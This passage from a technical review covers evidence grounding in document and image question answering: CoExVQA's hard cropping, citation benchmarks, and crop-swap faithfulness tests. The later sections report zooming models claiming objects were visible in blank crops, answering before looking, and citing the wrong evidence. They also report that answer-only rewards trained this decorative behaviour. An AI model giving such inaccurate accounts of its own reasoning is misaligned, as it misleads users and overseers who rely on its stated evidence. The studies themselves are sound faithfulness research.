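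The same problem appeared in *CropVLM* (2025), which trained a small network on 99,000 examples, some from DocVQA, to crop images tightly around the relevant region. The network's boxes were about the right size but in the wrong places. *CropVLM* concludes that IoU does not correlate strongly with answer accuracy and should not be used as a substitute for it. A version trained by reinforcement learning, without tight boxes to copy, chose much larger regions, which missed the evidence less often.

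CoExVQA's boxes are also loose. On DocVQA, the version that crops has an average IoU of 0.06, a coverage of 0.37 and an area ratio of 19.5. On the invoices of PFL-DocVQA, the figures are 0.47, 0.76 and 4.9. The looseness matters little to a person checking the boxes, since even on DocVQA they take up less than 3% of the page, compared with 23% for DocVXQA's masks. The low coverage is much more serious, because on DocVQA an average of 63% of the answer's area lies outside the box.

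### Training targets from OCR and a retriever

To get boxes for training, Indrehus and colleagues search the OCR output line by line for the answer. They look first for a line that matches the answer, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, then for one with the same digits, then for one that contains the answer, and last for one with similar spelling. If they find no match using Amazon's OCR service, they try again with PaddleOCR, an open system. They enlarge the matching box by 10% horizontally and 15% vertically.

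They checked 200 validation examples by eye. The search had found the right place for 170 and most of the answer for another 2, or 86% in total. Of the remaining 28, 14 had a wrong box and 14 had none. Training leaves out questions without a box, so the relevant error rate is 14 wrong labels out of 186, or 7.5%.

The omission also affects the test. CoExVQA's DocVQA results appear to cover only the 4,955 validation questions for which the search found a box. The other 7.4% of the validation set probably includes many of the hardest questions, with illegible scans or answers that aren't printed on the page.

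A label can also mark the wrong occurrence of the right text. If an invoice shows "$180,000" first as a subtotal and then as the total, the search takes the first matching line. When the answer is only part of a line, as in about 19% of the training matches from Amazon's OCR, the label is the box around the whole line.

Indrehus and colleagues drew 300 boxes by hand and retrained the model with 200 of them in the training set. ANLS rose from 0.43 to 0.48. They take this small gain as a sign that label quality is not the main limit on the model. However, the gain is surprisingly large given that 200 examples are only about half a percent of the training set. It could also be chance, since each score comes from a single run.

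The targets for the heatmap come from ColSmol-500M, a smaller relative of ColPali. In the training set, the highest-scoring 30% of the page in its raw heatmaps contained only 42% of the answer area, compared with about 30% for a random selection of the same size. Indrehus and colleagues raised this to 78% by suppressing mostly blank areas, as DocVXQA's clean-up does, and setting scores in the outer 7% of the page to zero. The same steps raised a larger retriever's figure from the chance level of 30% to 74%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from ruling out places where answers don't appear, which can be done without knowing the question.

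An experiment on the gating step also suggests that the heatmap barely helps the model find the answer. Indrehus and colleagues trained only the part of the model that predicts the box, using four kinds of gate and several weights for the heatmap targets. The FiLM gate did best, with a coverage of 15.6% at the highest weight, but it reached 14.4% with no heatmap targets. A simpler gate did better without the targets than with them. These results are inconclusive because each comes from a single run, and some runs started from different box sizes. The heatmap may still be useful to a person as a second thing to inspect.

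### The losses and the schedule

The full training objective adds up five penalties:

$$\lambda_1\,\text{MSE}(\hat{H}_Q, H_Q) + \lambda_2\,(1 - \text{GIoU}) + \lambda_3\,\lVert \hat{c} - c \rVert_2 + \lambda_4\Bigl(\sqrt{\tfrac{\hat{w}\hat{h}}{wh}} - 1\Bigr)^2 + \lambda_5\,\text{CE}(\hat{y}, y).$$

The first penalty pulls the heatmap towards the retriever's version $H_Q$. The next three train the box, which has centre $c$, width $w$ and height $h$. The last is the cross-entropy for the written answer.

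GIoU, or generalized IoU, solves a problem with plain IoU, which is zero for any two boxes that do not touch, so training gets no hint about which way to move the box. GIoU subtracts a term for the empty space between them. With $C$ the smallest box that encloses both,

$$\text{GIoU} = \text{IoU} - \frac{|C| - |\hat{b} \cup b|}{|C|}.$$

Two boxes of 100 by 20 pixels, side by side with a gap of 800 pixels, have a GIoU of −0.8. If the gap shrinks to 100 pixels, GIoU rises to −0.33, though IoU is zero in both cases. The centre penalty also helps move the predicted box towards the correct position, and the area penalty discourages boxes of the wrong size.

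None of the three box penalties measures whether the whole answer is inside the box. The best DocVQA model used weights of 2.5 for GIoU, 2 for the centre and 0.02 for the area. On a page 1,000 pixels wide, the loose box around "$180,000" gets a total penalty of 2.30 if it is centred on the amount. The box that cuts the amount in half gets a lower penalty, 1.77, even though nobody could read the total from that crop.

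The small weight on area partly makes up for this by letting the model predict large boxes when the position is uncertain. In one DocVQA run with an area weight of 0.10, the average box was 2.3 times the size of the answer and covered 10% of it. At 0.02, the average box was 19.5 times the size and covered 37%. With no area penalty, coverage reached 87%, but the boxes were 334 times the size of the answer, too large to explain much. Indrehus and colleagues also changed other weights between these runs, so the area weight may not account for the whole trend.

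During training, the weight on the written answer rises steadily from zero to its full value over the first 10 passes through the data, then stays there. This schedule gives the locator time to improve first, because most of its early boxes miss the answer. A reader that had to produce "$180,000" from a crop of the supplier's address could only learn to guess.

The schedule can only reduce this problem. Many boxes still miss the answer on DocVQA after training, so the reader probably kept training on crops that did not contain it. That may be how the reader learned to produce an amount like "$1,000.00" from a region with no readable text.

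### Four ways to confine the reader

Before settling on re-encoding, Indrehus and colleagues compared four ways of limiting the decoder to a region. They gave each one the correct box, so the locator could not cause any errors. This true-region test measures how well the reader does when the region is right.

Attention masking encodes the whole page once and lets the decoder attend only to the embeddings of patches in the box. Token pruning also uses the embeddings from the full page, but weights them by distance from the centre of the box and drops those below the median, which leaves about half the patches. The other two methods change the image and encode it again.

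| Method | ANLS, only decoder trained | ANLS, whole model trained | Exact match, whole model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention masking | 0.21 | 0.33 | 16% |
| Token pruning | 0.25 | 0.38 | 19% |
| Masking and re-encoding | 0.27 | 0.54 | 28% |
| Cropping and re-encoding | 0.79 | 0.87 | 78% |

Attention masking and token pruning don't restrict the reader to the chosen region, because the encoder has already mixed information from the rest of the page into the embeddings the reader receives. A different subtotal elsewhere on the invoice could still change the answer. After cropping, the rest of the page can affect the answer only by changing which box the model chooses.

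Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, show that this kind of mixing can make a classifier much less accurate. They compare bird classifiers that hide the background before encoding (early masking) with others that hide it afterwards (late masking). With supervised outlines of the bird, early masking scored 91.4% and late masking 90.7% on ordinary photographs, but on photographs with unfamiliar backgrounds the scores were 88.8% and 74.8%. The late mask covered the background, but traces of the background remained in the bird's embeddings and misled the classifier.

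The methods that leave the most information available score lowest on documents. One likely reason is that Pix2Struct's decoder could always attend to the whole page, so training didn't force the encoder to keep a word's content in that word's own patches. Attention masking improved from 0.21 to 0.33 once the encoder could adapt, which fits this explanation.

Magnification probably explains most of the gap between masking and cropping. Masking leaves the text at its original size, so a region that covers 3% of the page gets about 15 of the 512 patches. Cropping enlarges the region to a full-sized image and gives it all 512. The masked reader's low score therefore doesn't prove that hiding context hurts. Testing the unmasked page with 512 patches would have shown how much of the loss comes from coarse resolution, but Indrehus and colleagues compare the masked reader only with a Pix2Struct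 that uses 4,096 patches.

That unrestricted Pix2Struct has an ANLS of 0.77, lower than the cropped reader's 0.87. The cropped reader is given the true box, which solves the harder part of the problem and leaves it little to do but copy out the text, so its higher score does not mean that restricting a model makes it better at answering questions. The result does establish that a reader with the right crop can usually do without the rest of the page.

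Attention masking can be a hard restriction if it starts early enough. Aniraj and colleagues apply it inside every layer of the encoder that feeds the classifier:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if patch } i \text{ or } j \text{ is hidden} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The softmax turns $-\infty$ into a weight of exactly zero, so hidden patches pass no information to visible ones. A document reader could use the same approach to avoid large blank areas in its input, and could skip the hidden patches to save computation. It wouldn't enlarge the print, however, and Indrehus and colleagues did not test it.

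Encoding the page twice roughly doubles the computing time. One run through the DocVQA validation set took 1,731 seconds with ordinary Pix2Struct and 3,360 with cropping. Attention masking and token pruning took about as long as the ordinary model. The added networks increase the model's size by a smaller proportion, adding 48 million parameters to Pix2Struct's 282 million.

### Earlier models that located first

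The idea of finding evidence before answering is older than document question answering. In *Learning Visual Question Answering by Bootstrapping Hard Attention*, Malinowski, Doersch and colleagues (2018) wanted a model for photographs that would discard most of the image. But keeping or dropping a region is an all-or-nothing choice, so gradients can't be used to improve the locator.

One design has no separate locator. The network turns the image into a grid of cells, combines each cell with the question to get a vector $m_{ij}$, and keeps the $k$ cells whose vectors have the largest length $\lVert m_{ij} \rVert_2$. Training adjusts the kept cells, so the vector of an unhelpful cell should shrink until another cell can take its place. Indrehus and colleagues class this design as a hard bottleneck, which is right in that only the kept cells are passed on. But the cells come from a network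 that has already processed the whole image, so a kept cell can carry information from pixels outside its own square.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Locate Then Generate*, came closer to CoExVQA with a model for signs and labels in photographs. They too made box targets by matching answers to OCR words and trained the box with GIoU. They selected words by the share of each word's area inside the box, which is the same calculation as coverage. A language model then wrote the answer from the question and the selected words, but it also received the complete list of OCR words, so the selection served as a hint. This hint raised accuracy from 48.0% to 52.2%.

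In one example, a coin reads "united states of america", but the OCR system missed "united". The language model can supply the missing word from its knowledge of English. This improves answers, but it also means that an answer can include words the model did not read from the region or the OCR list. A hard restriction on pixels would not prevent this.

*Visual CoT* (Shao, Zong and colleagues, 2024) trains a general vision-language model to predict a bounding box, then crops the image to that box and encodes the crop. The model receives the tokens of both the original image and the crop, so on an invoice it could still take the total from anywhere on the page, although Indrehus and colleagues describe the method as restricting what the model can use. *VisReason* (2025) repeats the cropping over several steps and also adds each crop to what the model already has.

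### Systems that attach a location to the answer

Much recent work on documents aims to show where an answer is without limiting what the model reads. An early example that needs no training is *DLaVA* (Mohammadshirazi, Guha Neogi and colleagues, first released in 2024), which gives every text region on the page a numbered box so that a general-purpose model can tie its answer to a location. *DLaVA* reports IoU alongside ANLS because ANLS measures only the answer's text. But a model that read the whole page could still get a perfect IoU score, since IoU measures only where the box is.

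Several newer systems write the answer and its box together. *Switching Heads and Softening Tokens* (2026) makes such boxes more precise by switching between one output layer for text and another for coordinates. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (October 2026) describes a task in which the model outputs a record with two fields, the answer first and the box second. A model that writes from left to right finishes the answer before it starts the coordinates, so the box cannot influence the answer in this format.

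*M3Grounder* (Venna, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) produces the most detailed regions, replacing boxes with masks that follow the shape of the text. The model reads the whole page and writes its answer, inserting a special marker after each piece. A second network converts the model's internal state at that marker into three masks, for the phrase, the line and the surrounding block. Training penalizes masks that spill into the background, phrase masks that extend beyond their line, and line masks that extend beyond their block.

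The *M3Grounder* project page reports an F1 of 79.0 out of 100 for the model's masks on a benchmark that Venna and colleagues built and had people verify. Qwen3-VL, an open model of similar size, scored 60.6 after fine-tuning, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 43.4. The systems differ widely in how well they mark the supporting text, but these scores don't measure whether the answer depended on that text, because the masks come after the words they are meant to support.

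*M3Grounder* can mark several separate places for one answer, whereas CoExVQA predicts only a single box. If someone asks for both the invoice date at the top of a page and the total at the bottom, *M3Grounder* can give each its own mask. CoExVQA's box would have to leave one of them out or take in most of the page.

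## What happens when a model points to evidence but still sees the whole image?

Most large vision-language models that show their evidence still see the whole image. Some write a citation beside the answer, usually a page number and the coordinates of a box. Others call a cropping tool while they reason and receive the enlarged crop in addition to the original image, as in *Visual CoT*.

Write $x$ for the page, $q$ for the question, $v$ for the crop and $y$ for the answer. A zooming model computes $p(y \mid x, q, v)$, and nothing in the design prevents

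$$p(y \mid x, q, v) \approx p(y \mid x, q)$$

for every possible crop. The crop would then have no effect on the answer. A hard restriction avoids this by taking $x$ out of the reader's input. A citation that comes after the answer can't influence it at all.

The reasoning that a model writes around its crops doesn't close this gap. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) point out that a model's internal state can produce the answer directly, while the written reasoning serves as a justification. They had judge models check every step that described the image, and found that a model's accuracy was a poor predictor of how often its descriptions were false. They could also detect and rewrite false descriptions without lowering accuracy. These rewrites make the reasoning more accurate without making the answer depend on it.

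### Scoring the answer and the citation together

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models answer correctly but cite the wrong place. The benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which average 40.6 pages. Models have to cite complete elements, such as paragraphs, tables or figures.

An automated pipeline built the benchmark. A parser split the pages into elements, and an AI agent collected sets of elements that together could support an answer. Another model turned each set into a question and answer. Ma and colleagues discarded questions that a large model could answer without any document. They then masked the elements one at a time. If a strong model could no longer answer correctly, they labelled the masked element crucial evidence.

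This is the necessity test applied to whole elements, and it also misses information that appears twice. Ma and colleagues dropped questions for which no single element was crucial. Experts who checked 200 of the finished examples rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

A judge model grades each answer from 0 to 5 (Ans) and also grades how well the cited regions support it (Rel). Recall (Rec) is the share of crucial elements that a cited box matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. The joint score, strict attributed accuracy, is the share of questions that satisfy

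$$\text{Ans} \ge 4 \quad\text{and}\quad (\text{Rel} \ge 4 \ \text{ or } \ \text{Rec} \ge 0.6).$$

If a question has two crucial elements and the model cites only one, recall is 0.5. The answer can still pass if the judge rates the citation as good support for it.

| Model | Answer grade, out of 100 | Crucial pages cited | Crucial elements cited | Answer and citation both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
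| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 87.9% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 84.5 | 91.8% | 45.4% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4% | 31.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 57.8% | 11.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9% | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1% | 1.0% | 7.5% |

The answer grade is an average and the joint score is the share of questions that pass the joint test, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the percentage of correct answers with bad citations. A model that scored 3 out of 5 on every answer would have an answer grade of 60 and a joint score of zero. Comparing models is more informative. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus answer about equally well, but GPT-5.4 passes the joint test more than three times as often.

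Those two models received pages at the same resolution. Many open models received smaller images, which puts them at a disadvantage. Lower resolution appears to harm the citation more than the answer. When Ma and colleagues halved the pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer grade fell from 72.3 to 66.8, while its joint score fell from 22.5% to 11.8%.

Newer models may cite better than these, but a second benchmark from September found the same weakness. *DocAttriBench* (De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) labelled the evidence for 295,554 question-answer pairs by masking each element of the page and measuring how much less likely the correct answer became. Of the sixteen models tested without training on these labels, even the largest, with over 30 billion parameters, rarely scored above 35% for locating the evidence. Training models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the new data raised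 their scores by more than 20 points, enough to beat models four times their size. Models can therefore learn to point to evidence fairly easily, but this training doesn't teach them to take their answers from the elements they name.

### What a wrong citation proves

Ma and colleagues call a correct answer with a wrong citation an "attribution hallucination". In one of their examples, GPT-5.4 was asked what a contractor will charge per hour if a contract is extended. It correctly gave the technical lead's rate for the first extra year as $170, but cited a different price table, where the rate was $145. The cited table can't have supplied the answer, so GPT-5.4 presumably read the correct table and gave a well-founded answer with a wrong explanation.

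Ma and colleagues considered whether models fail because they draw boxes badly. They sorted the failures and found that only 1 to 5% came from an imprecise box near the right element. Another 35 to 52% cited the wrong page or element, and the rest were wrong answers. They conclude that the models cite the wrong evidence. However, a model that identifies the right paragraph but gets its coordinates wrong could also put its box on another paragraph, which this breakdown would count as a wrong element.

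Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, tested this explanation on 719 of the CiteVQA questions. They asked six open models to quote their evidence word for word instead of giving coordinates. A parser divided the document into blocks, and a retrieval model matched each quotation with the block that resembled it most, allowing each block only one quotation. The system ignored the models' page numbers because they were unreliable.

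When the models gave coordinates, they found at most 8.1% of the crucial elements. They found between 25.9% and 46.9% when they quoted the evidence instead, and the quality of their answers hardly changed. Among good answers, the share with bad evidence fell from 82–97% to 39–65%. Much of the apparent failure therefore came from difficulty expressing locations as numbers. The parser and retriever also helped, but after running control experiments, Liu, Zhang and Xiao attribute the improvement to information about location in the models' own words.

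They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, to quote better evidence. A judge graded the answer ($a$), the relevance of the retrieved regions ($e_{\text{rel}}$) and how completely they covered the evidence ($e_{\text{cov}}$), each from 0 to 5. The reward was

$$r = \frac{a}{5}\cdot\frac{e_{\text{rel}} + e_{\text{cov}}}{10}.$$

The joint score is zero if the answer is worthless or the evidence is irrelevant, even if the other is perfect. Training on 1,584 questions, without any labelled regions, raised this score from 22.4% to 33.8% and lowered the share of good answers with bad evidence to 28.4%.

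An accurate quotation doesn't show that a model's explanation is faithful, because the model could have answered from memory and looked for a matching sentence afterwards. A wrong citation doesn't prove that the answer had a bad basis either. To test whether the answer depends on the cited passage, someone has to change the passage and see whether the answer changes.

### Swapping the crop

Such a test is easy to run on models that zoom, because the tester can replace the crop while the model is still reasoning. In November, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues ran it on three open models, DeepEyes, PixelReasoner and CodeV (*Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, 2026). All three are based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and learned to zoom by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several responses and training favours those that earn the highest reward. The test used V*,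 a benchmark that asks about very small objects in photographs.

Each model chose its first crop as usual. The researchers then replaced that crop with one centred on the object or with a random one that didn't show it. A judge model classified whether the next step of the reasoning described the object as visible. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 95.6% of the replaced images they checked.

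| Model | Said a missing object was visible | Said a visible object was missing | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% | 50.0% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% | 55.2% |
| FaithTwI, the researchers' own model | 2.2% | 8.7% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes reported the object almost regardless of what the crop showed, including 98.0% of the time when the crop was solid black. It still had the original photograph, so its report could be true of the scene but false of the crop. Someone reading the reasoning would think the model had zoomed in and checked.

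CodeV had the opposite bias. It usually labeled the object absent and zoomed again, even when the object was clearly visible, so the extra zooming was not evidence of careful checking. CodeV would have scored almost perfectly on a test that used only crops without the object.

DeepEyes gave an answer before receiving the crop on 88.0% of the questions, and in 95.2% of those cases its final answer was the same. For example, when asked about the colour of a cart, it wrote that the cart was green, chose the matching option, and only then called the zoom tool. Early answering can't explain the other models' errors, because PixelReasoner answered early on only 21.8% of questions and CodeV on 8.2%.

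The crops also had little effect on accuracy. DeepEyes got 81.8% of the V* questions right with the tool and 83.8% without it. CodeV gained about three points from its tool.

### How training produces decorative crops

To see how the habit develops, Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training and tested the model along the way. Its accuracy without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Over the same period, the rate at which it reported an object in crops that didn't contain it rose from 51.7% to 100%.

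Their explanation is that the training questions became too easy. The reward depended mainly on the final answer, and a model that can answer from the whole image gets that reward whatever it outputs about the crop. Rewarding the choice of crop doesn't solve the problem. CodeV was rewarded during training for zooming into the right region, but it still answered that it didn't see most of the objects there.

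Zhao and colleagues therefore trained their own model, FaithTwI, on questions for which the correct crop makes a difference. Let $\text{acc}(x, q)$ be the current model's accuracy from the whole image and $\text{acc}(x, v^{+}, q)$ its accuracy when it also gets the correct crop $v^{+}$. A question enters training only if

$$\text{acc}(x, v^{+}, q) - \text{acc}(x, q) \ge \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed minimum gain. Suppose the model reads a serial number correctly in two of eight attempts from the whole photograph, and in seven of eight with the crop. The gain is 0.625, so the question is useful. If the model later manages seven of eight without the crop, the question no longer qualifies. Only 22.6% of the questions they checked during training passed.

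The researchers also needed to know which questions the model could answer directly, so they added a small reward for correct answers without zooming on questions it could already answer reliably that way. Some training images had the evidence blurred or covered, and the correct response to these was that the question had no answer. Before this training, the model was trained on 1,000 worked examples. In those that involved zooming, the reasoning described each crop and stated whether the object was visible, followed by either an answer or a look elsewhere in the image.

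FaithTwI answered 90.1% of V* questions correctly, compared with 78.5% for the base model. On HR-Bench 8K, a set of very high-resolution images, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 77.3%. Removing parts of the method shows where the improvements came from:

| Version | Correct about the crop | V* answers | HR-Bench 8K answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94.5% | 90.1% | 77.3% |
| No reward for direct answers | 92.6% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
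| No such reward and no selection of questions | 91.9% | 90.1% | 71.9% |
| No worked examples | 51.9% | 88.0% | 73.3% |

Choosing questions that need the crop and rewarding direct answers together raised accuracy on the largest images by more than five points and recognition by 2.6. But most of the recognition came from the worked examples. Without them, the model reported the object in 96.3% of crops that lacked it, about as often as DeepEyes. The examples taught the behaviour that the crop swap measures, so the high score is less surprising. The remedy also needs little data, since it used 1,000 examples compared with CodeV's 333,000.

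The test checks only a model's output right after the first crop and doesn't measure whether the crop determines the final answer. FaithTwI still gets 71.5% of HR-Bench 8K questions right when it can't zoom, so the original image is enough for most questions.

### Training for crops that contain the answer

In an earlier study, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) also swapped crops for misplaced ones, but recorded whether the final answer was still right. For comparison, they left the crops alone and inserted mistakes into the written reasoning.

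On V*, misplaced crops lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by 1.1 points and PixelReasoner's by 1.6. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 13.1 and 8.2 points. These are net changes, so answers that became correct can offset others that became wrong. Even so, the models relied much more on what they had written about the image than on the crops.

The study also measured whether the crops contained enough information to answer the question. A separate model, GPT-4o, received only the crops and answered 59.4% of V* questions correctly with DeepEyes's crops and 41.0% with PixelReasoner's.

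Liu, Pan and colleagues then made sufficiency part of the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\text{average amount of cropped image in the group}}{\text{amount in this response}}.$$

The first two terms reward a correct answer in the right format, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the third. The sufficiency term $r_s$ is 1 if a separate model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The term $r_m$ favours small crops. If the responses to a question use 400 image tokens on average, a sufficient crop of 200 tokens gets $r_m = 2$, and one of 1,600 tokens gets 0.25. Without this term, the model learned to crop very large regions, even the entire image, much as DocVXQA kept the whole page visible when its training rewarded only correct answers.

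With the new reward, the crops were sufficient for 75.9% of V* questions, but the model's own dependence on them grew much less. Misplacing the crops now lowered the score by 3.7 points on V*, a statistically significant drop, but by only 0.6 points on HR-Bench 4K, which could be chance. Mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8 points on both benchmarks. The new crops are useful because a person who looks at them is more likely to find the answer there. But the fact that another model can answer from a crop doesn't show that the original model did so.

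Liu, Pan and colleagues found no consistent relation between the faithfulness of the crops and the accuracy of the answers. Developers therefore have to train for better evidence separately in this design, because training for accuracy won't produce it.

### Citations in video and audio

The same separation between answers and evidence appears when models cite moments in a recording. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MuRGAT, a benchmark that requires a citation such as "audio, 0:42–0:46" for each checkable claim. Its score multiplies the share of checkable sentences that have a citation by the quality of those citations. Even the best models left about 30 to 35% of their claims without proper support.

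A model's accuracy reveals little about how well it cites its evidence. On questions about educational videos, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash both answered 86.0% correctly, but Pro scored 41.8 for its citations and Flash 56.9. Models that can't process sound also cited the audio track in up to 31.6% of their references, so those citations can't describe where the answers came from.

Wan and colleagues also tried to enforce the link between evidence and answer by making Gemini-3-Flash work through a program of small steps, each checked against the recording. On a set of 100 questions about everyday videos, this raised the citation score by an average of 9.6 points and lowered accuracy by 7.4. Just asking for citations had smaller and less consistent effects. It lowered Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy from 71.4% to 70.0% on the everyday videos and raised it from 85.3% to 86.0% on the educational ones.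 At least in this experiment, much of the loss of accuracy came from making the model follow its evidence.

### Why keep the whole image?

The main advantage of this design is that the model can recover from a bad crop. A zooming model can go back to the page and try again, whereas CoExVQA's reader receives only the boxed region, even when the box misses the answer. In the human evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, FaithTwI went back and tried again in 92.4% of cases when its first crop showed the wrong region.

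The full image also supplies context. *VisLens* (He, Kim and Akata, 2026) adds image crops to the input of existing models without retraining them. It translates the model's internal state at each image patch into likely words, matches these with the objects named in the question, and crops around the matches. The model then answers from both the crops and the original image. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on V* rose from 73.3% to 81.7%. On HR-Bench 8K, the gain was 12.8 points for questions about a single object but 7.5 for questions that compare objects. He and colleagues suggest that tight crops can remove surroundings needed for a comparison, and that the original image partly makes up for this loss.

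The same model did worse without the crops, so in this design the crops must have affected some of its answers, though a user can't tell which ones from an average gain. Accuracy on ordinary image questions, which didn't need the crops, stayed within about a point, so adding them did little harm there.

Removing irrelevant pages from a long document can improve a model's answers, provided that something other than the model has already found the pages with the evidence. When Ma and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B only those pages, its answer grade rose from 79.3 to 84.6.

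A single box can't cover scattered evidence, which is easiest to handle when the model sees everything and points to each piece. The questions in CiteVQA need 2.6 pieces of evidence on average, and 22% draw on more than one relevant document. To check whether an invoice matches a purchase order, a model that sees both documents can compare the amounts and cite each one. A clerk can then look up the two figures and repeat the comparison, even without knowing whether the model used the places it cited.

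## How much accuracy does the restriction cost, and where is it lost?

Under a hard restriction, a mistake by the locator usually becomes a wrong answer, because the reader can't recover from a bad crop by looking at the rest of the page. The table compares Pix2Struct, which is unrestricted, with the two document models that build on it and restrict their reader. Pix2Struct has two rows because Indrehus et al. and Souibgui et al. report different DocVQA scores for it.

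| Model | Patches | DocVQA: exact | ANLS | PFL-DocVQA: exact | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2Struct, in the CoExVQA study | 4,096 | – | 0.77 | 80% | 0.92 |
| Pix2Struct, in the DocVXQA study | – | 56% | 0.68 | 80% | 0.92 |
| DocVXQA | 1,024 | 38% | 0.54 | 43% | 0.66 |
| CoExVQA, masking | 512 | 10% | 0.24 | 35% | 0.63 |
| CoExVQA, cropping | 512 | 34% | 0.43 | 61% | 0.78 |

Even on invoices, where CoExVQA does best, the share of answers that aren't exactly right rises from 20% to 39%. Indrehus and colleagues describe the same result more favourably, as closing 46% of the gap to the unrestricted model:

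$$\frac{0.78-0.66}{0.92-0.66} = \frac{0.12}{0.26} \approx 0.46.$$

The gap in this calculation is between DocVXQA and Pix2Struct, so the figure measures progress over the earlier restricted model. More than half of the gap remains. On DocVQA, the same formula gives −0.48 because CoExVQA scores lower than DocVXQA there.

DocVXQA loses accuracy both from its training and from hiding most of the page. Souibgui and colleagues' test of the trained model on unmasked pages separates the two effects. On invoices, training alone lowered ANLS from 0.92 to 0.79, and hiding most of the page lowered it further to 0.66. On DocVQA, ANLS fell from 0.68 to 0.65 and then to 0.54. Hiding the page lowered ANLS by about the same amount on both datasets (0.13 and 0.11), so the larger total drop on invoices came mainly from the training. Souibgui and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of handling clear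 and masked pages in one network.

### Finding the region and reading it

For CoExVQA, the true-region test allows a similar split on DocVQA. Pix2Struct scores 0.77 from the full page, a reader with the correct crop scores 0.87, and the complete model, which has to predict the crop, scores 0.43:

$$\underbrace{(0.87-0.77)}_{\text{reading the correct crop}} + \underbrace{(0.43-0.87)}_{\text{predicting the crop}} = 0.10 - 0.44 = -0.34.$$

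At face value, reading from a small region costs nothing and the whole loss comes from finding it.

The true box gives away much of the answer. For 61% of the validation matches from Amazon's OCR, the boxed line contained only the answer, so the reader could copy it without using the question. The locator has to do most of the task, which is choosing the right line, such as the total rather than the subtotal.

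A fairer test uses regions that people drew before anyone wrote the questions. *SciEGQA* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) did this for scientific papers. Annotators first boxed every complete unit on a page, such as a paragraph, a figure with its caption or a table with its title and notes. Experts then wrote 1,623 questions and chose the boxes each one needed. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, answered 69.7% of the questions correctly from the full evidence pages and 77.0% from the correct regions. When it had the right pages but had to pick the regions itself, it answered 51.3% correctly.

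The pattern therefore doesn't depend on boxes that fit the answer tightly. Giving the model the correct regions raised accuracy by 7 points, while having to pick them lowered it by 26. But reading errors matter more here than the DocVQA figures suggest, because the model got 23% of the questions wrong even with the correct regions. The test also favours restriction in one respect. The experts had to write questions that could be answered entirely from the regions they chose, so no question depended on context from elsewhere.

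De Grandis and colleagues tested on DocVQA itself whether a correct region contains enough to answer the question. Their evidence regions are whole layout elements, such as a table or a paragraph, so a region does not mark where the answer begins and ends. They showed two models only the selected element and measured the log-likelihood of the answer, averaged over its tokens. It rose by 0.14 for one model and 0.65 for the other on DocVQA questions, but fell slightly for both on two sets of questions about long documents. These results support the view that a correct region is usually enough, though the researchers had already removed questions without one clear piece of evidence.

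Another weakness of the split is that the reader that scored 0.87 trained only on correct boxes, while the reader in the complete model trained on predicted boxes, many of which missed the answer. Some of the 0.44 may therefore reflect a worse reader. Giving the complete model the true boxes would separate the effect of a worse reader from the effect of wrong boxes.

Other runs show that the reader alone can cause a large loss of accuracy. Indrehus and colleagues also built CoExVQA on Donut, a document model with 200 million parameters. On DocVQA, this version's boxes covered about as much of the answer as the standard version's (0.38 against 0.37) and were about the same size, but its ANLS was only 0.27, compared with 0.43. They had kept Donut's encoder frozen, so it could not adapt to enlarged crops. With the larger version of Pix2Struct, the best masking run also scored lower than the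 best cropping run (0.31 against 0.48), even though it covered more of the answer area (47% against 39%).

### Tight regions against accuracy

The DocVQA cropping runs with different area penalties show how accuracy changes with the size of the box.

| Box size relative to the answer | Coverage | Exact match | ANLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | 0.10 | 10% | 0.19 |
| 7.5 times | 0.27 | 26% | 0.37 |
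| 19.5 times | 0.37 | 34% | 0.43 |
| 334 times | 0.87 | 27% | 0.40 |

A small box that is even slightly misplaced can miss the answer or cut through characters. Indrehus and colleagues suggest that a clipped 7 may look like a 1. Scores improve as the box gets larger, up to about 20 times the answer's size.

The last run breaks this pattern. Its boxes contained 87% of the answer area on average, more than twice as much as in the best run, but it scored lower. If finding the region were the only difficulty, this model should have scored far above 0.43. With such large boxes, the crop enlarges the text much less, and the reader must also identify which of the visible words answer the question.

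Tightening the boxes reduces accuracy much less on invoices. Boxes 4.9 times the size of the answer gave an ANLS of 0.78, and boxes 3.1 times the size gave 0.75. A company that processes uniform documents can therefore use fairly tight regions and lose little accuracy beyond what is already lost by restricting the reader.

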